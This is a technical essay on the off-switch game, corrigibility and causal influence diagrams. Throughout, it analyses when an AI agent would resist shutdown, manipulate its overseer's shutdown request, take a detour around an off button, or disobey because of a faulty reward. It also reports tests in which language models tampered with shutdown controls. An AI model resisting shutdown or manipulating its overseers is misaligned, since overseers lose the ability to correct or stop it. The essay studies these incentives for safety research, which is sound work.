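# Causal influence diagrams and incentives in the off-switch game

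## The off-switch game and the diagrams used to describe it

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a robot that works for a human, where the human holds an off switch that the robot can disable. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the game in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to work out when such a robot would leave the switch alone. "Robot" is used loosely here and can stand for a booking assistant or, at the extreme, all the world's AI systems taken together.

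Causal influence diagrams (CIDs) are graphs of decision problems that show what a decision-maker knows, controls and is trying to achieve, and which things cause which. Researchers, many of them at DeepMind, use CIDs to predict what a capable agent would have reason to pay attention to or interfere with, and an off switch is an obvious candidate for both.

### Why a fixed goal works against the switch

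A machine that maximises the expected value of a fixed utility function, such as the number of coffees it delivers, can end up guarding its power supply even without a survival instinct. Stuart Russell's slogan for this is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine delivers no coffee while it is off, so a plan that rules out interruption has a higher expected utility than the same plan with some risk of it.

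Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that an agent with almost any utility function scores higher on that function by staying on and keeping it, so the agent has reason to resist both shutdown and reprogramming. This is true even if the agent learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it would judge the proposed change by its present goal and rate it badly. Patience seems to make the problem worse, since *The Shutdown Problem* contains theorems implying that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate a shutdown button.

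Soares and colleagues called an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists correction from outside, and they gave four minimum requirements:

1. It at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
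4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents (which must be corrigible too).

This informal definition was hard to turn into mathematics. One approach is to add a reward for shutting down when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent can have a reason to prevent the press if this reward is too small, or to provoke it if the reward is too large. The agent is indifferent at a value in between.

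### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead gave the robot the goal of doing whatever is good for the human, but left it unsure what that is.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can *act*, carrying out some action a immediately and bypassing the human, for example by disabling the switch. It can *wait*, announcing a and leaving the decision to the human. Or it can *switch itself off*. Acting gives the human a utility of U_a, which may be negative, and switching off gives 0 by convention. If the robot waits, the human either presses the switch, for a utility of 0, or allows the action, for a utility of U_a, so waiting does not itself lower the utility of either outcome.

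The human and the robot share the payoff and differ only in what they know. The human knows U_a but cannot write her utility function down for the robot. The robot has a probability distribution over U_a and some belief about how reliably the human chooses. From here on, L stands for the human's values, which determine U_a, and U is the utility that actually results.

Write π(U_a) for the probability that the human, once asked, lets the action proceed. The robot's incentive to wait is

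Δ = E[π(U_a)U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

where E is an average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better of the other two moves. If Δ is positive, waiting is the robot's best move. If Δ is negative, the robot does better without asking.

Suppose, for example, that the robot thinks U_a is +2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, and switching off has a value of 0. If the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when U_a is at least 0, then waiting yields +2 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, for an expected value of 1.4. So Δ = 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, which is the expected loss that the human's veto removes (0.3 × 3).

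Theorem 1 of *The Off-Switch Game* generalises this by showing that, with a rational human, Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes. If the robot gives some probability to U_a being positive and some to its being negative, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the only best move. A rational human presses the switch only when the action would have done harm, so the robot, which shares the human's objective, loses nothing by being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a classic result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value to someone who can use it.

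The theorem still holds when the assistant is confident about what the human wants, but the incentive to ask first is smaller. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's belief about the booking's utility is uniform between −10 and 90, so he is 90% sure that she wants it. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40, while asking first has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but he gains only 0.5 by doing so.

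The incentive to wait disappears when the robot is certain of U_a. By Corollary 1, waiting is then optimal if and only if the human is rational. If the robot knows that U_a is +2, waiting yields 2 when the human always approves, the same as acting, and less when the human sometimes presses the switch by mistake. Waiting can therefore never beat the best alternative. The coffee machine is an example, since a conventional agent takes its reward function as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a matching result for a version in which the human communicates preferences and the robot estimates utilities from them. When the human is only boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

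### When the human makes mistakes

Nobody is rational in the sense of Theorem 1. Suppose the human in the +2/−3 example makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever value U_a has. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 3 × e = 1.4 − 2.3e

which falls below the 0.5 from acting once e passes 0.9/2.3, or about 0.39. That is quite a tolerant robot. It would defer to someone who gets a third of such decisions wrong.

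The tolerance depends heavily on the robot's prior, though. In Neth's hotel case, Alice's answer misleads with a small probability, and Rob stops asking once that probability exceeds about 1.2%. When the error rate is the same in both directions, the break-even point is the smaller of the expected gain and the expected loss from acting, divided by their sum. This is 0.9/(1.4 + 0.9) for the two-valued example and 0.5/(40.5 + 0.5) for the hotel. A robot that expects almost no loss from acting will therefore tolerate almost no human error. No prior makes a robot defer to someone who is wrong more than half the time.

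The direction of the errors matters as well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) showed that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's best move depends on five numbers: the probability that U_a is at least 0, the average of U_a when it is at least 0 and when it is negative, and the chance that the human chooses correctly in each case. If the human in the example wrongly stops a good action with probability e₁ and wrongly allows a bad one with probability e₂, waiting is worth 1.4(1 − e₁) − 0.9e₂. When e₁ is 0, this never drops below 0.5, even if the human approves everything, so a lenient overseer gives this robot no reason to bypass the switch. The robot has a reason to do so only if the human might stop a good action.

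Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a case where bypassing the human seems right, in which a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, the toddler has poor judgment, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

In the extreme case, the human's choice is unrelated to U_a. If she allows the action with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U_a], or p × 0.5 in the example. This is never more than the robot would get from the better of acting immediately and switching itself off, so it has no reason to wait for her decision.

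Theorem 2 combines these considerations for a robot whose belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². In words, the incentive to wait equals the robot's uncertainty times the human's sensitivity to what is at stake, minus the cost of being overruled at random. In symbols,

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action changes as U_a rises. E[π′] is the average of that slope over the robot's belief and is a rough measure of rationality. C is the event of a *correction*, in which the human overrides the robot's best guess by pressing the switch when μ is positive or letting the action proceed when μ is negative. Pr(C) is the probability of a correction, and |μ| is the absolute value of the mean.

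The proof uses a known identity for normal distributions, E[U_a π(U_a)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. Subtracting max{μ, 0} from both sides gives the theorem. If the human decides by coin flip, π′ is 0 and Δ = −|μ|/2, which is the lightning case. If she is rational, π jumps from 0 to 1 at U_a = 0, and E[π′] is the density of the robot's belief about U_a at that point. With μ = 1 and σ = 1, Δ is about 0.08, and doubling σ raises it to about 0.40.

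Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether designers should make the robot as unsure as possible, using a variant of the game in which a designer builds a robot for an unknown customer and the robot gets a noisy reading of that customer's preference. The designer can inflate the robot's uncertainty by making it treat the reading as noisier than it is. This increases the robot's incentive to wait, but the value the robot produces peaks when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, and falls beyond that. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose among, because a robot with no idea what the customer wants cannot pick a sensible action to propose.

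### What the human has to know

The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In one of its examples, an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy (made for 1.0) or modern (made for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Modern code is worth +5 on 2.0 and −5 on 1.0, where it crashes the computer.

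If the assistant always waits, the best the human can do is approve on 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best joint plan has the assistant bypass a flawless overseer half the time. Garber and colleagues also proved, more reassuringly, that if the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, some optimal plan has it always wait. The worry is that a very capable system would see more than its overseer does.

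The analysis also assumes that asking the human does not reduce the human's utility. If asking reduced it by more than 0.9 in the +2/−3 example, the robot would just act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the switch is the only source of information about U_a in their model. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide. All of this assumes that the robot's model of the human's utility is roughly right, which Carey (2017) showed to be a weak point in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*.

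The "CIRL" in that title is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In this framework, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, and the robot has to learn it from what the human does. The off-switch game is a one-round instance in which the robot learns from whether the human presses the switch.

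### Causal influence diagrams

We can use the algebra above to calculate how much the robot gains by waiting, but only with numbers that nobody has for a real system. Causal influence diagrams (CIDs) can be drawn without those numbers because they require only the causal structure.

A CID is a graph of nodes and arrows without cycles. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, divide its nodes into three kinds. *Chance* nodes, called structure nodes in the paper, are facts about the world that the agent does not directly set. *Decision* nodes are the agent's choices. *Utility* nodes are what the agent tries to maximise, and no arrows leave them. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node represents information, meaning that the agent sees that variable before choosing, and it does not see variables that lack such an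 arrow.

For the off switch, a small graph will do. It borrows its letters from Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*:

```
L ───► H ───► D ───► S ───► U
│                           ▲
└───────────────────────────┘
```

L is the human's values. H is her request, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. D is the agent's decision, S is the outcome (S = 0 means off), and U is the human's utility, which the agent also maximises. The arrow from H to D means that the agent sees the request, and the lack of an arrow from L to D means that it doesn't see the values behind the request. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw CIRL with the same pattern over many time steps. A hidden parameter influences both the human's actions and the reward, and the agent observes only the actions.

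Here the human is a chance node, but the diagram differs from the lightning case because an arrow runs from L to H. A chance node whose value depends on L can be as informative as any rational player.

A *structural causal influence model* (SCIM) adds the numbers back. It consists of a CID, a function for every node except the decisions, and a probability distribution over independent background variables that supply all the randomness. In the SCIM for the +2/−3 example, L is "good" with probability 0.7 and "bad" with probability 0.3. H is 1 if L is good and 0 if L is bad, except that a background variable flips it with probability e. S copies D, where D = 1 means proceed. U is 0 if S = 0; otherwise it is +2 if L is good and −3 if L is bad.

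D has no function until someone supplies a *policy*, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it decides. An *optimal* policy is one with the highest expected utility. With one yes-or-no observation and one yes-or-no decision, there are only four deterministic policies, so their expected utilities at various error rates are easy to list.

| Policy | e = 0 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.4 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
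| Always proceed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do as requested | 1.4 | 1.17 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Do the opposite | −0.9 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The top three rows show the game's three moves, with the same values as before. In the game, pressing the off switch takes effect automatically, so a robot that distrusts the human has to bypass her beforehand. In the SCIM, however, the agent hears the request before choosing, so at e = 0.4 it listens to a shutdown request and continues anyway. Neth distinguishes deferring from learning in this way. An ideal agent that can listen without penalty and then choose never does worse by listening, but it may not do what it is asked. The two versions give the same result when the human is rational.

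An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value. The intervention do(H = 0) replaces the function for H with the constant 0 and leaves every other function unchanged, as if a technician had shorted the button. This differs from observing H = 0, which means that L is certainly bad when e = 0. Under do(H = 0), L is still good with probability 0.7, because the shutdown request no longer depends on the human's values. Everitt, Carey and colleagues use interventions to define response incentives, which concern whether an agent has reason to respond to a variable, and instrumental control incentives, which concern whether it has reason to influence one.

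The last tool is *d-separation*, a graphical test of whether one variable can carry information about another once certain variables are known. The test covers every path between the two, regardless of the direction of the arrows. Where a path runs straight through a node (A → B → C) or branches out from it (A ← B → C), knowing the middle node blocks the path. Where two arrows collide (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless the middle node or something downstream of it is known. If every path is blocked, the two variables are d-separated and therefore independent, given the known variables, in every model with that graph.

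Collisions, where two arrows point into the same node, are the odd case. If a faulty wire could also trigger a shutdown request, the diagram would have an extra arrow into H. The wire's condition is unrelated to the human's values, but once a request has come in, learning that the wire has shorted makes it less likely that she objected to anything.

In the graph above, conditioning on D blocks the path H → D → S → U. The path H ← L → U stays open because it branches at L, which the agent never sees, so the request can carry information about utility even when the decision is known. Without the arrow from L to H, H and U would be d-separated given D, and the agent could ignore the request without losing expected utility, whatever the probabilities and utilities are.

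## The incentive to heed an off switch and the incentive to control it

A shutdown request can change an agent's behavior, and the agent can also influence whether the request is made. Everitt and colleagues define these two directions of influence separately and give a test for each that requires only the graph.

They discuss off switches only briefly, in a sentence that cites the off-switch game and says designers may want a system to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. Their worked examples are a university's grade predictor and a content recommender, so the two off-switch graphs below are applications of their theorems, not their own examples.

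### Three definitions

*Value of information* is what an agent gains by seeing a variable before it decides. If V* is the expected utility of an optimal policy, then for a variable X

value of information of X = V*(with the arrow X → D) − V*(without it)

and X has value of information when this difference is positive. X must not lie downstream of D, because an arrow back into D would make a cycle. By Theorem 9, a graph admits value of information for X if and only if, after we add the arrow X → D, X is *not* d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of D, given D and everything else the agent observes. "Admits" means that at least one model with that graph has the property.

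A *response incentive* concerns what moves the decision, whether or not the agent sees it directly. Let b be a setting of the background variables, D(b) the decision that a policy then produces, and D_x(b) the decision it produces if an intervention also sets X to x. The policy responds to X if

D_x(b) ≠ D(b) for some x and some b

and X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The word "every" matters, since an agent with even one optimal policy that ignores X loses nothing by ignoring it. To test a graph, delete each arrow into D that comes from an observation failing the test of Theorem 9. By Theorem 12, the graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if a directed path from X to D survives the deletions.

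The grade predictor example shows that a graph can admit a response incentive on a variable that has no value of information. An applicant's race affects which high school she attended, and the school affects her education and so her university grades. The predictor takes her school as input but not her race. Race has no value of information, because it adds nothing once the school is known. But a change of race would change the school and hence the prediction, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. The predictor also takes her gender as input, but gender has no bearing on grades in this example. The analysis therefore removes the arrow from gender to the prediction, and no response incentive on gender is possible.

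An *instrumental control incentive* (control incentive for short) concerns the agent's influence on a variable. Let X_d be the value X would take if the decision were d, and let U(X_d) be the utility when X takes that value while everything else goes as it does under the agent's actual policy. There is a control incentive on X if, for some observation o, every optimal policy has

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

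for some alternative decision d. In other words, the decision's effect on utility *by way of X* makes a difference. By Theorem 18, a graph admits a control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to a utility node. In the recommender example, the posts that the system shows can change users' opinions, and opinions change what users click on, so the graph admits a control incentive on opinions. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original opinions, which breaks the path. They also interpret Stuart Russell's worry about AI systems manipulating their overseers as a control incentive on the overseer's behaviour, which is close to the off-switch case.

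These definitions replaced two broader ones. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, defined an "observation incentive", which is another name for value of information, and an "intervention incentive", which is present when the agent would gain from being able to set a variable at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that these definitions include cases where the agent cannot observe or influence the variable. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot would have an observation incentive for altitude even if the sensors were broken beyond repair. Their replacement for the observation incentive requires that the variable can influence the decision, and their replacement for the intervention incentive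 requires that the decision can influence the variable. For an off switch, this removes some false positives. A robot might do very well if it could make its owner easier to please, but if no path runs from its decision to her values L, it has no control incentive on L.

### Heeding the request

The diagram of the off-switch game must be redrawn before it can show an incentive to heed the switch. In the original game, the human chooses after the robot moves, so her choice is downstream of the robot's decision D and can have neither value of information nor a response incentive. The human's request must therefore come first, and the robot's original option of waiting becomes a policy of doing what she requests.

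```
L ───► H ───► D ───► U
│                    ▲
└────────────────────┘
```

This graph leaves out S, which only copies D here. H and U are still connected through L when D is known, so H passes the test of Theorem 9, the arrow H → D stays, and the graph admits a response incentive on H, the request. It also admits one on L, through the path L → H → D. The agent never sees the human's values, but they can affect its decision through her request, just as race affects the predicted grade through the school.

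With the +2/−3 payoffs, an agent that cannot see H does best by always proceeding, which gives an expected utility of 0.5. An agent that sees a rational human's request can expect 1.4. The value of information of H is therefore 0.9, which equals Δ, the robot's incentive to wait in the off-switch game.

Δ and the value of information differ when the human errs often enough. At an error rate of 0.4, Δ is −0.02, but the value of information is 0 because an agent that receives the information can still ignore it.

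L can also have value of information. If the human never errs, the agent can learn everything relevant about L from her request. If she errs 10% of the time, doing as requested yields 1.17, and seeing L directly would raise that to 1.4. The agent would then gain from finding out what she values in some other way, such as reading her email. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues compare this to a poker player sneaking a look at an opponent's cards.

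If a coffee machine has a fixed objective and knows it, the diagram has no arrow L → U. The only open path from H to U ran through L, so removing this arrow makes H d-separated from U given D. Theorem 9 then removes the arrow H → D, so no response incentive on the request is possible, whatever the probabilities. If running is worth 10 to the machine and being off is worth 0, it gets 10 by always running. The human's reasons for wanting it off don't affect its utility, even if they are excellent and the machine knows them.

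This means that nothing in the machine's objective gives it a reason to obey her. It might still obey, since obeying would also be optimal if running and stopping had equal value under that objective.

### Controlling the request

If the designers avoid this by building the machine to always stop when asked, the interesting decision becomes an earlier one, D1, which comes before the human has made up her mind.

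```
D1 ───► H ───► S ───► U
```

Fixing the later decision D2 as obedience leaves D1 as the only decision, so Theorem 18 applies. The path from D1 to U runs through the request H, so the graph admits a control incentive on H.

Running is again worth 10 and being off 0. The human asks for shutdown with probability 0.5 if the machine doesn't manipulate her, and with probability 0.1 if it does. Manipulating gives an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and not manipulating gives 5, so manipulating is optimal. If we give H the value it would have had without the manipulation, expected utility falls from 9 to 5, so this model has a control incentive on H.

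Without the built-in obedience, the same machine could ignore her request and get the full 10, so it would have no incentive to influence what she asked for. Forcing an agent with a fixed objective to heed the switch therefore gives it a reason to control the switch.

A control incentive can be present even when the optimal agent does not manipulate the human. Suppose manipulating her lowers the machine's utility by 5, which adds an arrow from D1 straight to U. Manipulation now yields 9 − 5 = 4, so the machine does nothing and gets 5. But U(H_d) is the utility when the machine does nothing, and so incurs no penalty, while her request is what it would have been under manipulation. Its expected value is 9 rather than 5, so the control incentive remains. The incentive indicates that influence over the request would be valuable if the penalty for gaining it were ignored.

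An agent that serves the human instead of a fixed goal needs the arrows L → H and L → U. Adding them leaves the path D1 → H → S → U in place, so the graph still admits a control incentive on H, though the influence may now be welcome. For example, with the +2/−3 numbers and a human who errs 10% of the time, obeying her has an expected utility of 1.17. If the agent can use D1 to explain the situation so well that she stops making mistakes, that rises to 1.4. The agent therefore has reason to explain, which most people would call informing her.

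But suppose she errs 40% of the time, explanations don't help, and the agent *can* talk her into approving everything. Obeying her own judgment is worth 0.48, and obeying her after the persuasion is worth 0.5. An optimal agent would persuade her because the expected result is better for her. The graph is the same in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish informing from manipulating, and methods that cut the link from D1 to H risk preventing both.

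### How far to trust the graph

A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it, however contrived the model is. To prove that a suitable path is enough for a graph to admit a control incentive, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it. Other models may lack an incentive that their graph admits. In the heeding graph with the +2/−3 numbers, for example, always proceeding is the best policy for every error rate between about 0.39 and 0.61, so there is no response incentive on H in that range.

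Almost all probability distributions make two variables dependent when the graph allows it, and Everitt and colleagues thought in their 2019 paper that this known result could probably be adapted to incentives. The off-switch example counts against this for response incentives. Except at exactly 0.5, the request carries information throughout that range, but not enough to change the best decision. Carey (2024), whose doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* extends the incentive framework, leaves open how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one.

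The graph can rule out an incentive but cannot guarantee one. This is enough for the control question, because designers want the agent to have no incentive to control the off switch, and a missing path can establish that. The graph is less helpful for heeding, because designers want that incentive to be present.

Even a response incentive that is definitely present may not be reassuring, because an agent can respond to a request without obeying it. If the human is wrong 80% of the time, the best policy is to do the opposite of what she asks, which gives an expected utility of 0.94. Every optimal policy then responds to her request, but the agent runs exactly when she tells it to stop. An agent that copied itself to another computer on hearing a shutdown request would also be responding to it.

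The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The fixed-goal machine gains 4 by manipulating the human and the well-meaning agent gains 0.02, but both graphs contain the same path. Carey considers this one of the main limits on the framework's relevance to safety, because much of what people care about in a shutdown depends on exactly how one variable responds to another.

All of this assumes that someone has drawn the right graph. The ideal case, according to Carey, is one where experts know what causes what but not the exact quantities. With less knowledge they can't draw the graph, and with plenty of experimental data they may not need it. Fixed graphs are also awkward when the causal structure itself changes, and disabling a switch is arguably a change of that sort. (A modeller can handle it by adding an arrow from D1 to S and letting S ignore H once the agent has cut the wire.)

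Whether there is a control incentive can also depend on what the modeller calls "the agent". Carey gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a system that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the whole system as an agent maximising reward, it can have an incentive to control the future state of its environment. If the modeller treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the system's influence on that state becomes a side effect and the control incentive disappears. The physical system and any harm it does are the same in both cases.

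An analysis of control incentives can miss side effects. A recommender may shift its users' opinions because the most persuasive videos are also the ones they would have clicked on anyway. By analogy, an assistant rewarded for cheerful progress reports might lull its overseer into never using the switch, even if it has no incentive to control the shutdown request. Carey defines a separate *impact incentive* for such cases, which is present when every optimal policy moves a variable away from where some baseline policy would have left it. Carey and colleagues had earlier warned about proxies: removing the incentive to control one variable achieves little if controlling another leads to the same behaviour. The problem could easily go unnoticed if the graph shows no incentive to control the button but omits the overseer's attention.

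The basic theorems also cover only one decision, whereas an agent that can first influence a request and then ignore it has two. Carey gives the example of a combination lock whose code is 9, 9, where the second digit matters only if the first was right. Similarly, at D1 the agent has a reason to influence the request only if the request will affect D2 or something else that affects S. Carey's thesis extends the definitions to several decisions and proves that the single-decision tests can still rule incentives out. The modeller treats every decision except the one of interest as a chance node, and if the resulting diagram has no path of the kind the test requires, the incentive is absent.

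In the last chapter of the thesis, Carey regards the framework as a success at organising safety problems but only a partial success at improving the design of real systems, and notes that few experimental projects have used it. One obstacle is that removing an incentive to manipulate people requires knowing how the manipulation works, or how people would have behaved without it. A capable agent may have learned some of this, but the knowledge can be spread over millions of weights and hard to extract.

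Another obstacle is the definition of a control incentive. In the example where manipulation carries a penalty of 5, U(H_d) describes a human who behaves as if the machine had manipulated her when it has not. No experiment can create this situation directly, so measuring the incentive's strength requires further assumptions. Carey recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, rather than developing the concepts first and then looking for uses.

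Finally, the definitions describe optimal policies, and trained models may not have one. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defended it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. They also noted that incentives often depend as much on what an agent believes as on what is true. For example, a language model that mistakes a shutdown request for a forgery faces a different decision problem from the one in its designers' diagram.

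Tests published in 2025 and 2026 found that language models do sometimes resist shutdown, but that this is uncommon in most settings and depends on how the task is set up. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* revisited an environment in which other researchers had seen models resist shutdown, and traced Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to a misguided attempt to finish its task. The resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, a change that arguably adds an arrow from H to U in the graph. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models realistic computer tasks with an official route and a shortcut, such as tampering with shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in about one run in twenty, and considerably more often when the official route was blocked. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026),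 in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. The models complied in the great majority of cases, but some carried on even after verifying the request, often because they put the task first. Compliance was generally worse without the verification tool, and some models that reliably obeyed genuine requests also stopped for fake ones planted in their files. These tests measure only whether a model heeds a shutdown request, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would score as fully compliant.

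## Carey's objection: an agent with a wrong reward model may ignore the switch

People reach for an off switch when something has gone wrong and nothing else has fixed it. Carey's 2017 paper argues that the off-switch theorems offer no assurance in just those situations. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A shutdown button is for cases in which the other safeguards have failed, for example because the system is ignoring its operators' instructions.
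2. The theorems that predict deference assume that the agent has a correct prior and a correct reward function.
3. So the theorems give no assurance in cases where the safeguards failed because the prior or the reward function was wrong.

If the designers got both right and the agent is about to do harm out of ignorance, the theorems still apply. The conclusion is also only that obedience is not guaranteed, since a faulty agent might still obey. Carey therefore constructs games in which a faulty agent disobeys.

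### A sign error

Carey's games extend a model from *Should Robots be Obedient?* by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in which a human recommends an action at each step and the agent decides whether to take it. The agent knows the reward function except for a parameter θ, which corresponds to L, the human's values. Carey adds a chance that the reward function itself is wrong.

The agent chooses between a safe path, worth 1, and a risky path, worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky path is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, and the agent calculates the risky path's worth as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The agent assigns zero probability to such an error. It assumes that the human recommends the best action more than 99% of the time and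 otherwise picks at random.

The faulty agent takes the risky path whatever the human recommends, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to her expected value. At best, she gets 2 in the 50% of cases where θ is 0, and 1 in the 45% where θ is 1 and the agent is sound. Her expected value is therefore at most 1 + 0.45 − 2.5 = −1.05, so she would be better off without the agent.

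Adding a shutdown button partway along the risky path does not help. The faulty agent carries on because it assigns 0 to shutting down and 2 or 54 to continuing.

What does help is taking the decision away from the agent. If the designers hard-code it to shut down on request, the human can recommend the safe path and then ask for shutdown if the agent sets off along the risky one anyway. This earns 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. (She could average 1.45 by also allowing the risky path whenever θ is 0.)

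The remaining games keep the hard-coded obedience but add a detour that rejoins the risky path beyond the button.

| Game | What the faulty agent does | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Button, agent decides whether to obey | Ignores the request | −1.05 at best |
| Button, hard-coded obedience | Stops when asked | 0.9 |
| Free detour round the button | Takes the detour | −1.05 at best |
| Detour, and 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a sound agent | 0 |
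| Compensation for shutdown, detour costs 0.01 | Goes to the button and stops when asked | 0.9 |
| Compensation for shutdown, detour earns 0.01 | Takes the detour | −1.05 at best |

The faulty agent takes the detour to avoid the button, where it would have to obey a request to shut down. In its model, carrying on is always right, so the human would only ask for shutdown by mistake. A mistaken shutdown would lose it the whole reward, and taking the detour doesn't reduce that reward.

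Giving the agent a reward of 100 for shutting down makes a faulty agent harmless, but it also makes a sound one useless. A simple form of *utility indifference* instead rewards the agent for shutting down by as much as it would have expected from carrying on. Whether this works then depends on whether the detour brings a loss or a gain, even of a hundredth of a unit. Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small loss, because the agent might find another use for the button's physical or computing resources. The detour can also represent an agent disabling its own ability to shut down.

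### The same error in the diagram

Carey's paper does not use causal influence diagrams, but the decision at the button has the same graph as the decision whether to heed a request in the off-switch game, so we can apply Everitt and colleagues' definitions to it.

With the correct reward, an agent that cannot see the human's request H expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 50 = −24 from proceeding, so it stops and gets 0. If it can see the request and the human never errs, it proceeds only when θ is 0, which raises its expected reward to 1. The request therefore has a value of information of 1, and every optimal policy responds to it.

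With the faulty reward, proceeding is worth 2 or 54 and stopping is worth 0. The only optimal policy is to always proceed, so the request carries no useful information. By the definitions, this model has no response incentive on H. Its graph still admits one, so a designer who checked only the graph would not detect the problem.

The faulty agent starts out exactly as unsure about θ as the sound agent, and θ makes a difference of 52 to both. But the faulty agent assigns zero probability to proceeding being harmful, and under Theorem 1, waiting is strictly better than acting only if the agent assigns that some probability.

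### Replies to the objection

The theorems are true on their own assumptions, and Carey agrees that they apply if the prior and the reward function are free of errors. Garber and colleagues describe Carey's paper as relaxing the assumption that the human and the AI have exactly the same payoffs, so a defender of the theorems could fairly reply that Carey is analyzing a different game. But designers who have made a sign error do not know that the theorems' assumptions fail for their system.

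Another reply is that an agent should sometimes disobey. Milli and colleagues studied an agent that infers the human's values from her orders and acts on the average of its inferences. They proved that if its model is correct, it never does worse in expectation than an agent that always obeys, and does better if she is not perfectly rational. This advantage grows as her judgment gets worse. In the long run, the agent follows only the orders that are best.

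They also found that the advantage depends on the agent's model. In their simulations, an agent whose model left out some features the human cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a blindly obedient agent. An agent whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. They concluded that designers should err on the side of richer models and, for the time being, of obedience.

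Milli and colleagues also proposed a check for missing features. The agent obeys for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation, and tests whether its model can account for the orders it receives. If the model can't, the agent keeps obeying. Carey replies that a fault elsewhere in the system can defeat this check. Suppose the agent's world model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the agent always performs the bad one when it tries to do either. The human orders the good action every time, and the agent predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the check and the trial ends. It then performs the bad action indefinitely, so if the good action was shutting down, the agent never shuts down.

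I think most readers would feel that the most promising reply is to make the agent uncertain about more things, including whether its reward function has the right sign.

In Carey's game, a little doubt about the sign seems to be enough to make the agent obey a shutdown request. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to the minus sign. Suppose the human always asks for shutdown when continuing would leave her 50 worse off, and otherwise asks by mistake 1% of the time. Obeying is then the agent's best choice once q exceeds about 1.1%.

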